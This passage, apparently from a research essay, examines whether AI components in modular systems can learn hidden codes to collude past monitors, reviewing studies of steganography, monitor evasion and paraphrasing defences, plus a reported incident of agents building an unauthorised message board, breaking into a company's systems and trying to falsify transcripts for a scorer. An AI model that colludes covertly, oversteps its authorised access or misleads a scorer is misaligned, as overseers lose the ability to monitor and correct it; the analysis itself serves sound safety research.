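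Dung and Mai's own results are discouraging, though they call their analysis exploratory. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing. Three were vulnerable both to collusion and to sudden or extreme gains in capability: training a model on another model's feedback, debate, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The analysis deliberately leaves out monitoring, so it provides no direct evidence about paraphrasing or limits on capacity. But all three use some AI systems to check or train others, as many monitored modular systems do.

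Their practical advice is to value a defence that fails under different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable on its own. Three measures against covert channels seem to qualify, at least in part. The first is to examine the internal activity that produced a plan as well as the plan itself. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, who thought collusion was possible but not certain, wanted people to do this. The check doesn't depend on the wording of messages, although a capable model might learn to mislead it too. The second measure, withholding information, works however clever the components are, but it doesn't stop a one-bit request for approval, which contains no secret. The third limits the harm from such a request by restricting what approval can achieve. For example, ordinary software could block any change to where payments go until a person confirms the new account.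 Even if the coder and the reviewer secretly agreed to pass the flawed code, payments would not go to the new account without that confirmation.

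## Whether training teaches components a hidden code

A reviewer can read a hidden bit in the coder's report only if the two share a rule for interpreting it. A narrow coder could not devise such a rule, but training can build one in small steps if a developer trains the coder and the reviewer together and scores them on a shared result. This can happen even in networks far too weak to plan anything.

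### How a signal grows under a shared score

Suppose half of the coder's changes are risky and half are routine. The pair scores a point when the reviewer checks a risky change thoroughly or a routine change quickly. The report form has no field for risk, so the reviewer has to guess.

The coder mentions the tests first with probability 1/2 + s when the change is routine, and 1/2 − s when it is risky. The reviewer chooses the quick check with probability 1/2 + r when the tests come first, and 1/2 − r when they come last. Both s and r lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the pair's average score is

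1/2 + 2sr

If s and r both start at 0.02, the score is 0.5008, hardly better than guessing. But while both are positive, increasing either one raises the score. Training that follows the slope therefore pushes both up until the reviewer can tell exactly which changes are risky from the order of two clauses. If both had started at −0.02, the pair would have reached the opposite convention and the same perfect score. In practice, noise in training can easily outweigh an advantage of 0.0008, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure but not how often a code would form.

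This score doesn't favour a hidden signal over an open one. If the form had a field for risk, the coder could fill it in and the pair would score just as well. Training favours hidden signals when the information is useful but another constraint, such as a rigid format or a penalty on certain words, prevents a component from stating it plainly.

### A photograph stored in a map

CycleGAN, an image-translation system, was under both pressures. It learns to turn one class of image into another without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps and another turned maps into photographs. Two more networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, and the translated images had to pass as real. A photograph converted into a map and back also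 had to come out close to the original.

These demands conflict because a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of individual trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues raised the contrast in such areas of the map, they found a fine pattern that real maps lacked.

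They then added noise to the maps to see whether the reconstruction depended on this pattern. Noise of about three levels on a 256-level scale, too faint to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, while smoother disturbances had little effect. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

The receiving network had also adapted. Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make this network produce a photograph of their choice, and the changes required became smaller as joint training went on. The receiver was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns, which they interpret as cooperation. This corresponds to r growing alongside s.

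Neither network could do anything except translate images, so both met the legibility argument's premise about limited abilities as fully as any component could. The premise about readable messages still failed, because training can build a code into a component that is too limited to devise one itself.

However, the hidden information consisted of details that the score required. CycleGAN gives no reason to think that two narrow networks would exchange a plan that neither could form and that nothing in training rewarded. The coder and the reviewer could learn a signal for "let this one through" only if their shared score improved when the reviewer let changes through. That could happen, for example, if the developer counted approved changes per hour.

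A hidden code is also harder to learn in text than it was for CycleGAN. CycleGAN's map consisted of continuous pixel values, so training could calculate how a small change in any pixel would alter the reconstruction, and correct the sending network accordingly. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. Language models that work together usually learn by reinforcement instead, where they produce whole outputs and receive a score that gives little information about which words helped.

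Chu and colleagues proposed adding a channel to the map for the leftover details, so that the network would not have to hide them. They left testing this to future work. The remedy would also suit text, where the equivalent for the coder is a field for risk on the report form.

### Penalties on words

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested the combination of a useful fact and a penalty for stating it. They studied a model's written reasoning, which it produces and then uses itself, so their results concern messages between models only by analogy. In outline, the score was

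reward = task reward − penalty for forbidden strings in the reasoning

and a simple program searched the text for the forbidden strings.

In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers penalised the multiplication sign, the model wrote "times". When they also penalised the common words for multiplication, it switched to another notation. When they expanded the list of penalised terms to about 70 entries, it used a look-alike symbol that was not on it.

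In another task, the same kind of model tracked a coin through a series of flips while "heads" and "tails" were forbidden. In successful runs it wrote arbitrary letters instead, such as "R" and "L". To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. Accuracy stayed at 98% with a similar opening that had no letter, so the model was using the letters to keep track of the coin.

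The last task tested how far such substitution spreads. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, and during training the researchers penalised it for using the characters' names. In stories with names they had never penalised, the model still replaced many of the names with nicknames, initials, generic nouns or Chinese text, and it began to do so almost as soon as the penalties started. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly level.

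The evidence that the substitutes carried information is less direct than in the coin task. Performance dipped when the names nearly vanished and recovered as substitutes spread, but the researchers classified the substitutes by hand, and some examples are muddled or unintelligible. The habit generalised only from some names to other names. Skaf and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to avoid trivial words would later conceal harmful plans.

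Most of these codes would not fool a person. Anyone who read "R" and "L" in a problem about coins would soon work out what they meant. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic relative to a particular monitor, and their monitor could only match strings. Models also found a code in only one of three runs of the final coin experiment, despite extensive tuning, and they learned faster when the researchers suggested one. The researchers take this as weak evidence that current models have difficulty finding arbitrary codes unaided.

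An accident in an early version of the names experiment may matter more for modular systems. The instructions asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write characters' names in lower case too, so the string search missed them. Developers give every component instructions about format, and a harmless instruction could make a particular convention easier to learn during training.

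When training penalises what a single model writes, the model may stop writing its reasoning down and do the work internally, without needing a code. In a modular system, the coder can't pass information to the reviewer that way, because the reviewer receives only text. If the shared score depends on information that the coder isn't allowed to state, all the training pressure is on the coder to convey it through wording. Skaf and colleagues cite a study of systems of several language models, in which Mathew and colleagues found that pressure from the environment could lead the models to develop and use hidden codes spontaneously.

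This result affects how a developer should use the monitor. Suppose the monitor flags reports that mention payment routing, and the developer subtracts points for each flag while still rewarding the finished software. Training will favour reports that convey the same information without being flagged. This pressure disappears if the monitor's verdict only stops a job or alerts a person, and never enters the training score. The result doesn't undermine Ought's preference for supervising the steps of a task, provided the developer doesn't also reward the outcome. Skaf and colleagues expect a model trained with only the penalty to write empty or useless reasoning, since it gains nothing by preserving the information.

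### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Components can also come to resemble each other without joint training if a developer distils one from another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "subliminal learning". They gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it write text unrelated to that trait, filtered out anything that hinted at the trait, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest.

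In the simplest version of the experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then to continue sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 10,000 of these sequences, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a more worrying version, the teacher (the model that generated the numbers) was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions. Students of aligned teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Training a student on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about school mathematics, filtered and with correct answers, had a similar effect.

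The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. When Cloud and colleagues paired different models, the trait did not reliably pass from one to the other, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher takes a small training step d_T. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by roughly J·d_T, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student learns to copy that output under a squared-error score, its own step d_S is proportional to JᵀJ·d_T, and so

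d_S · d_T ∝ ‖J·d_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about, and except in rare cases it points partly in the same direction. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore also moves the student towards the teacher's preference for owls. If the two models start from different weights, they have different sensitivities and J no longer cancels in this way, so the guarantee no longer holds.

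Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is in language models. Cloud and colleagues found it less consistent in open-weight models, where preferences for some animals did not transmit at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning, which makes the results on GPT models hard to explain.

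The study is encouraging for someone who wants to build a system from varied models, but it is narrow because it concerns training data rather than messages between models. When Cloud and colleagues showed a model the teacher's number sequences without training on them, the model's preferences did not shift. A reviewer with fixed weights should therefore not pick up the coder's traits in this way by reading its reports.

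The distinction is less clear when developers fine-tune specialists on an agent's logs, as *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends. If one general model produced the logs and the specialists share its base model, unwanted traits could pass into all of them, even if someone has checked every line. Starting the specialists from different base models would probably prevent most of this. But Cloud and colleagues warn that the effect might also occur between different models if a developer first trained one to imitate the other, which is common in industry.

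Two components that share a trait don't necessarily share a code. Having the same quirks might help them settle on a convention, but the owl experiments didn't test that. Using different base models also offers less protection when components are trained together, because they can still learn a code. CycleGAN's two networks did opposite jobs, but they learned a shared code because the training score rewarded it.

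### How developers train multi-agent systems in 2026

Current practice is more favourable to the legibility argument than the CycleGAN case might suggest, though not for safety reasons. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviews a curated set of 84 works and describes the most common arrangement as training only the orchestrator and freezing the sub-agents. The set is not a representative sample, so "most common" is Zhang's judgement, not a measured share.

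The best-documented commercial example comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the sub-agents are fixed copies saved at intermediate stages of training, and the orchestrator treats their replies as observations from its environment. The Kimi Team says it chose this design because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit when the whole group succeeds or fails, and because training every agent at once is unstable. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the current K3 Swarm product, names the same training method for a system of up to 300 sub-agents.

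Freezing one side prevents the mutual adjustment that produced CycleGAN's code. Suppose r is fixed in the formula for the coder and the reviewer. If the reviewer ignores clause order, r is zero and the coder gains nothing by varying the order. But if the reviewer has a slight bias, training will still push s as far as it can go. An orchestrator could therefore learn odd wordings that exploit its sub-agents' fixed biases. Chu and colleagues showed something similar with images. They altered maps to steer a receiving network that they held fixed, although earlier joint training had made it easier to steer.

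In the other direction, the orchestrator could learn to read habits in its sub-agents' reports. If a frozen coder tends to mention the tests last when a change is difficult, the orchestrator may pick up the cue and learn slightly more than the report states. But the coder never learns to convey more this way, so the leak is limited to what the habit already reveals.

Some developers instead train sub-agents to serve a frozen main model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes, for example, a search agent that is rewarded only when the main model answers correctly from the documents the agent found. Here too, the receiver can't adapt to the trained sender. The risk of a hidden code is greater when the sub-agent writes its own summaries than when it passes on documents unchanged, because it has far more choice of wording.

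Joint training also exists and is becoming more practical. Zhang lists several methods that update the orchestrator and the sub-agents together, and one that stabilises such training by adjusting each agent's training signal separately. Other methods use a single set of weights for both planner and worker. According to *AgentJet* (2026), conventional training software requires every agent in a team to share one model. The same weights then hold both sides of any convention, as in the experiments of Skaf and colleagues, and a change that teaches the planner to send a signal can help the worker to read it. *AgentJet* lets developers train several different models together instead, but those models would still be learning from a shared result.

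For now, the difficulty of assigning credit to individual messages offers some protection. Of the 84 works in Zhang's set, only two give a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those explicitly estimates how a different message would have changed the outcome. Training needs such an estimate to determine that one clause order works better than another. Better methods would help components write clearer reports, but they would also make useful hidden signals easier for training to find. Training already distorts messages in cruder ways. Zhang notes that orchestrators pad their communication when a judge scores each message.

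Training every component separately and keeping it fixed once the system is assembled best preserves the legibility argument. The coder's score could depend on whether its code passes tests, and the reviewer's on whether it finds flaws that people planted in code from other sources. Neither score would depend on how the other component reacts to a report, so training would not reinforce a link between particular wording and a particular response. The developer would give up any performance that joint training would have added.

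If the orchestrator has to be trained while working with sub-agents, the next best choice is to freeze the sub-agents, particularly if the developer changes them often during training. A wording that exploits a quirk of one sub-agent would then tend to fail with the next. *Kimi K2.5* describes switching from small sub-agents to larger ones during training, for efficiency. If the components are instead trained jointly on the outcome, nothing supports the premise that their messages are readable, and adding penalties for what the messages contain creates an incentive to make them unreadable.

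An operator who buys finished models may not know which of these arrangements produced them. Zhang found that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding products that run several agents, does not disclose whether their developers train the agents to coordinate.

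## Whether a hidden code can form without training

If an operator installs finished models and never retrains them, the models can't learn a new hidden code through changes to their weights. But a language model can also learn from the text in its input. If that text includes earlier exchanges and their outcomes, the model can adjust its next answer without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it might allow a coder and a reviewer that never trained together to develop a hidden code while they work.

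In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with pairs of models. In each round, the sender saw one of four secret values and sent a message that was supposed to be about something else. The receiver read the message and guessed the value. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers gave the models no code, no example of one, and no open channel for agreeing on one. The only feedback both models received was whether the guess was correct, and the receiver never saw the right answer after a wrong guess.

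### Choosing among four sentences

In the simpler experiment, the sender picked its message from four ready-made summaries of a site inspection report. The report never changed, and all four summaries meant the same thing. The researchers told the sender to keep the value confidential. They told both models to maximise the team's score but did not explain how it was calculated. No monitor took part.

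Nine pairings of models each played 15 games of 24 rounds. In tests after play, six of the nine scored above chance. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and the most capable one in the study, were 95% accurate. Sol interpreted messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with accuracy well above chance, but when Sol sent the messages, Sonnet made the same guess in every final test.

Dineen and colleagues measure how well the two sides agree by

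J = (1/K) Σ_s Σ_m q_S(m | s) · q_R(s | m)

Here K is the number of possible values, q_S(m | s) is the probability that the sender chooses message m when the value is s, and q_R(s | m) is the probability that the receiver guesses s when it reads m. J is the pair's expected accuracy. It can't exceed

V = (1/K) Σ_m max_s q_S(m | s)

which is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly. When V is higher than J, the messages already contain information that the receiver hasn't learned to read. This happened early in the games. The researchers used each game's final messages to work out what every sentence had come to mean, then applied that key to messages from round four. The key was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time. The sender's habits had apparently begun to form before the receiver understood them.

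A code this small is easy to learn. Four sentences can be matched one-to-one with four values in only 24 ways, and each success or failure rules some of them out. If the sender never changed its assignment, a receiver that discarded assignments inconsistent with the results so far would average 71% after four rounds and 97% after eight. Sol pairs in a related test reached only 53.8% after eight rounds, perhaps because the sender was still changing how it matched sentences to values.

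### Free wording and a monitor

The other main experiment is closer to a real modular system. The sender works for a security company and the receiver for its customer. One of four network connections is malicious, and only the sender knows which. The sender writes a one-sentence update of 12 to 20 words, the receiver then chooses a connection to block, and the team scores if it is the malicious one. But the sender has instructions to keep the finding confidential and to state only what a short public report supports. A monitor reads the report and the update, and has instructions to block any update that discloses or encodes confidential information or goes beyond the report. After each round, the sender also learns which connection the receiver blocked.

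Five models each played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds, and Sol was always both the receiver and the monitor. The table gives the average results of the tests run after play. A rejected message counts as a failure.

| Sender | Final accuracy | Accuracy without the receiver's history | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
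| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor rejected nearly all its final messages, so we can infer little from its score about whether the receiver could have read them. The monitor passed most of Luna's messages, but the receiver learned nothing from them. The average for Opus combines three games in which a channel formed with seven in which none did.

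Two further tests confirmed that the wording carried the secret. When the researchers replaced Sol's updates with one standard reply, the receiver's accuracy fell to 27.5%. When they swapped in an update that Sol had written for a different finding, the receiver chose that finding in all 160 cases.

The monitor missed some messages it should have caught. Of the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra, four contained a recognisable code that spelled out the answer, and dozens made claims the report didn't support. Dineen and colleagues excluded all of these and examined the remaining 228. The receiver identified 220 of the findings with its history and only 63 without it. In some cases, the updates for two findings differed only in a slight rewording of the same fact about the investigation team. A stricter monitor reading one message at a time would have had no grounds to reject them. These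 messages work the same way as the order of the coder's two clauses.

### How far the result extends

Each message only had to identify one of four values, which takes two bits. Larger codes were much harder to learn from feedback. In a separate test with 64 sentences and an unfamiliar assignment of sentences to values, accuracy was 3.1% after 24 rounds. A one-bit "let this one through" signal would be easier to learn than the four-way code.

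The public report was also the same in all 60 rounds, so a change in wording could not reflect a change in the facts. The coder's reports would describe different work each time, and a reviewer would have to separate the signal from ordinary variation. This may slow learning without preventing it. In an earlier study where the researchers allowed the sender to signal through the report's wording, all seven pairs of Sol models developed a working channel even though the report varied between four versions.

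The number of games is small, and the set-up seems to matter a lot. In another early version, which told the sender to keep the value confidential, only two of twenty Sol games met the researchers' standard for a channel, so a secret, a shared score and a capable model are not always enough for one to form. The researchers built the version in which all ten games succeeded from this one, but the two differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

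The monitor's main handicap was that it saw each message alone, with no record of earlier updates, which connection the receiver blocked, or whether the team scored. A monitor with that record might have done much better. In 30 of the four-sentence games, a simple table listing the guess that had most often succeeded for each sentence reached 61.3% accuracy, close to the receiver's 64.7%. Such a table would be less useful with free wording, because many sentences appear only once.

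### Rewriting the updates

Dineen and colleagues also tested paraphrasing. A separate copy of Sol, which saw only the public report and the approved update, rewrote the update before delivery. When they did this to the final updates of the ten Sol games, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, which was still better than chance.

The result was different when the paraphraser rewrote messages from the first exchange onward. Three new pairs started more slowly than matched pairs whose messages arrived unaltered, but by round 60 they had reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while the matched pairs all reached 100%. The new pairs learned to communicate through the paraphraser even though the sender had a record of its own wording, the receiver had a record of only the rewritten version, and neither had any indication that messages were being rewritten.

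Part of the explanation may be that the paraphraser didn't always preserve the facts. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of established messages, it described logs as already under active review when the original described them as available or awaiting review. Such a change can itself become a signal if only some of the sender's wordings trigger it. Only ten of the final tests in the three new games involved an original and a rewrite that stayed within the report and stated the same facts. The receiver got nine of those right with its history and two without it, so some information apparently survived faithful rewriting, but ten tests from two games are too few to show how much.

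To find out whether a paraphraser works, an operator should therefore leave it in place while the components interact for a long time. A test on messages from components that have never encountered it will make it look more effective than it is.

### What the channel needed

In 20 matched four-sentence games between copies of Sol, accuracy was 94.7% when both kept their histories. It fell to 24.7%, which is chance, when the researchers erased the receiver's history before every round, and to 38.8% when they erased only the sender's. Even without its history, the sender almost always used the same sentence for one of the four values, which a receiver with a memory could learn to recognise. In the billing example, resetting the reviewer would therefore matter more than resetting the coder.

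The receiver needed only a short memory once the code existed. In the monitored experiment, a receiver that kept just its latest eight rounds still identified 95.6% of Sol's findings.

Feedback was just as important. The researchers continued twenty Sol games from round eight, once with feedback and once without. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.5% with feedback and ended at 58.1% without it. In games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, accuracy stayed at 25% when the pair never received scores, and it was no better when the researchers replaced the true scores with scores drawn from earlier rounds.

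Decoding also depended on experience with the same partner. When Sol received the history of a different game instead of its own, it decoded only 33% of Sonnet's messages. Each pair had settled on its own convention, so learning to read one coder's messages would help a reviewer little with the next coder's.

These conditions leave out motive. The experiment supplied one by design, since the team could score reliably only if the receiver learned what the sender was supposed to withhold. The sender had instructions to follow the rules as well as to maximise the score, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether Sol deliberately broke the rule or drifted into wording that happened to work. Either way, the harm is the same for an operator who needs the secret kept.

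### Agreement without any communication

Two models might not need any practice to share a hidden code if they would independently expect the same one. People often coordinate in a similar way. When asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100 because these numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on tasks of this kind. One of their measures is the probability that two players picked at random made the same choice:

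CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of players and m_j is the number who chose option j. If eight of ten players choose one option and two choose the other, CI is 0.64, compared with an expected 0.5 if everyone chose at random.

The models coordinated about as well as people did on one set of questions from earlier human studies. They did clearly worse on another set, especially where the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often than mixed groups, which supports Drexler's preference for components with different histories. But models from different developers also agreed on many questions, so variety reduces shared expectations without eliminating them.

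Giving a model more time to reason did not help. After long deliberation, one model often picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. This is mild evidence against part of Yudkowsky's objection, which relies on very capable systems working out what the others will do. But these were simple matching games, and the models were far weaker than the systems he had in mind.

Sharing a code is harder than choosing the same option, because both sides must match every message to the same meaning. Dineen and colleagues tested whether copies of Sol could do this in games that openly allowed signalling. They asked separate copies to match four weather sentences with the numbers 1 to 4. The copies chose the same order, from a clear sky to a thunderstorm, and a receiver with no experience decoded every message. When the sender used an assignment that conflicted with this order,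 the receiver at first got every message wrong and needed about eight rounds of feedback to correct itself.

The effect depended on the messages. With four inspection summaries that had nearly the same meaning, a new receiver began at chance (25%), even when the sender used the assignment that both sides had favoured when questioned separately. Sol pairs also began at chance in the monitored experiment. But the receiver in one of the successful Opus games identified 13 of 16 findings with no history, so it must have been able to guess that code.

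Shared expectations are therefore most useful for forming a hidden code when messages have an obvious order and both components are copies of one model. A narrow form doesn't necessarily prevent such a code. If a form offered the coder four interchangeable labels in alphabetical order, two copies of a model might match them to the same four private meanings without any practice. Allowing only one approved phrase for each fact would remove the choice of label that this code depends on.

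### A pipeline of stateless narrow models

If the operator of the billing system starts every component afresh for each job, keeps no notes between jobs and never tells the reviewer whether the approved code worked, the system lacks the memory and feedback that the channel needed. If the operator also rotates components from different developers, the components lack regular partners. The experiments suggest that a hidden code would not form in such a system unless the components already shared one from training or could guess one.

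But the operator has to make everything the component reads stateless, as well as the component itself. A shared memory, such as the one in Żywot and colleagues' system, or a project history attached to each request could give the reviewer a record of the coder's past wording and its results. A single long job might also provide enough history if the reviewer sends the code back many times. Sol pairs were already well above chance after eight rounds of the four-sentence game, so the operator would have to reset the reviewer more often than every eight rounds or withhold the outcome of each round.

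A reviewer with no memory, however, can't learn that a particular coder tends to forget a certain kind of test, so it will ask for the same correction repeatedly. Memory and feedback help components work together, but Dineen and colleagues point out that the same experience teaches them to pass on what they should withhold. The operator might keep most of the benefit by storing lessons in a fixed format that people have approved and leaving out the original messages, though nobody in these studies tested that.

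The effect of narrowness is harder to judge, because every model in the study was a general-purpose language model. A narrow coder might not reason about what a reviewer will infer. But learning from feedback in the input is a broad skill, and a specialist fine-tuned from a general model could retain it. Luna's failure shows that some general models can't establish this channel as senders, at least in 60 rounds, but it doesn't show that narrow models can't.

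### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on separate cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

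The agents had built the board inside a service that supplied them with software packages, and stored messages there as folder names. This was a covert channel in the wide sense, because nobody intended the service to carry messages. It wasn't steganography, because the agents wrote in terse but recognisable English. They began their messages with the same two letters, probably so that other agents would see them first.

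People could read the messages, but METR found individual entries difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Most of the 1.2 million raw entries were encoded fragments of files, apparently because a folder name can't hold a whole file. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, whose errors the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents on the board, however, often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense. METR suggests that they may have had an implicit shared context, because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. That would be a form of shared expectation that arose naturally, without any intent to hide anything.

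This isn't a clean example of communication arising without training. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. An internal research model responsible for most of the activity had trained while an earlier message board existed.

Supporters of the legibility argument can point out that very capable agents with a strong incentive to coordinate wrote in plain language, and that investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from the record they left. On this view, the main failures were in containment and attention. The agents communicated outside any approved interface, which breaks the premise that components communicate only through monitored messages, and people didn't act on what they could see. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced suspicious activity to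 an evaluation that was using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although this is its own judgement in hindsight.

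Critics can reply that the agents had little reason to hide their messages, because nothing on the board suggested that anyone was screening it. Agents would have written openly whether or not they could use a hidden code, so the open messages are very little evidence that these agents couldn't. The agents did expect a check elsewhere. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their work, and many looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. METR and OpenAI both found that these efforts were aimed at the scorer and not at human reviewers. Still, the efforts show that the agents were willing to mislead an overseer when they thought their score depended on it.

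The search for messages was also better suited to finding open ones than hidden ones. Besides the marked entries, the service held about 18.8 million others. METR worked with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that these didn't look like intentional communication, but a well-hidden message wouldn't look like intentional communication either. Nothing in the two reports suggests that hidden messages existed, and the agents didn't need them because they had a convenient open board.

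The incident is more directly relevant to the stateless pipeline. OpenAI had set up separate agents to work on different tasks, with no approved way to communicate. Through the board, they gained a lasting memory, regular partners and information about what had worked, the same conditions under which Sol pairs developed a code. An operator who relies on components having none of these has to check every shared service the components can write to, including those that exist only to install software.

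## Which models can pass hidden messages

A coder and a reviewer may have the memory, feedback and incentive needed for a hidden code but lack the ability to use one. This could help defend systems of narrow models. If models below some capability threshold cannot reliably hide or read a payload, an operator who kept every component below it would not have to find and close every channel. But passing a hidden message takes several skills, and models do not acquire them all at once.

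### The skills involved

- Agreeing on a code: the sender and the receiver have to attach the same meaning to the same feature of a text.
- Hiding a payload: the sender has to write a message that carries the payload, does its ordinary job and looks normal.
- Reading a payload: the receiver has to pick out the relevant feature and turn it back into information.
- Reasoning under cover: a model has to work through one problem in text that appears to be about another, and use the hidden steps to reach its answer.

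Reasoning under cover matters most for a single model whose chain of thought people monitor. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, it has to either show them to the monitor or disguise them. Components that exchange messages need to hide only their conclusions. For example, the coder can notice a flaw while it computes its answer, or in working notes that nobody else reads, and then hide "let this one through" in its report. It would need the fourth skill only if the monitor also read its notes and the scheme was too complicated to work out without them. Otherwise, a modular system is at risk as soon as its components have the first three.

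Those three combine roughly as follows:

P(success) = P(agree) · P(hide | agree) · P(read | hidden)

If each probability is 0.5, one message in eight gets through, and if each is 0.9, almost three in four do. Steady progress on each skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of messages that get through. If someone supplies the code, or training builds it in, the first probability is close to 1 and the components need only the other two skills.

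### Early tests

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) divided these skills further and tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they told GPT-4 that it was working with a copy of itself, the two copies independently named the same simple scheme in 56% of attempts but agreed on the steps of a complex one in only 16%. GPT-4 could convert text into one standard encoding and back 92% of the time, and into another and back 54% of the time. Anyone can see that text encoded this way is unreadable, so this skill is only one part of hiding a message.

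The perfectly secure method that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved possible requires much more of a model. Without tools, the model would have to simulate the probabilities of its own next words, then solve a mathematical problem to match the payload to them. GPT-4 found the best solution to that problem only in the smallest case, with two options on each side. It also failed every attempt at standard encryption on its own but succeeded with a tool for running code, so an operator has to assess a model together with its tools.

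Motwani and colleagues also tested the whole process. A sender had to hide a secret word in a short text, using a paragraph of background knowledge that it shared with the receiver but not with an overseer. An attempt succeeded if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 18% of runs and GPT-4 in 26%. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 2 scored 7% with 70 billion parameters and 9% with 7 billion. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk for now, but that the improvement with GPT-4 made continued testing essential.

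*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) tested both prompted and fine-tuned models. According to a later summary in *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), models passed hidden messages of up to 32 bits, but only with prior coordination. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not develop secret messages of its own through reinforcement learning.

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues tested whether models could hide short messages from a monitor, with and without extra help. The models failed under ordinary conditions, but could succeed when they had both an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to coordinate on a scheme. The study found less evidence that models could hide their reasoning. Many modular systems already provide something like the scratchpad, because components often keep working notes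 that they don't include in their messages. An operator who reads those notes removes one of the two kinds of help.

### Hiding without reasoning

*NEST* distinguishes between hiding a message the model already knows and working out an answer in secret. For the reasoning test, Karpov used five models, of which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the strongest, and up to four kinds of puzzle, such as multi-step arithmetic and solving mazes. He adjusted the difficulty for each model until it solved nearly all the puzzles when it wrote out its steps but failed most of them when it had to answer immediately. The model then had to answer an everyday question while secretly working on a puzzle, using a scheme that Karpov supplied.

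A hidden solution counted only if the answer was right, a monitor detected nothing, and the same model failed the same puzzle both when it answered immediately and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The full stops test whether producing more text is enough to help, since each extra token gives the model more computation regardless of its content.

Across 18 combinations of model and puzzle, with 50 trials each, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most combinations. Hidden reasoning did no better than the full stops. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 puzzles only with the full stops and none only with hidden reasoning. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 18 and 9. Some models ignored the instruction to hide their work, some refused, and others produced text that looked right but contained no coherent message.

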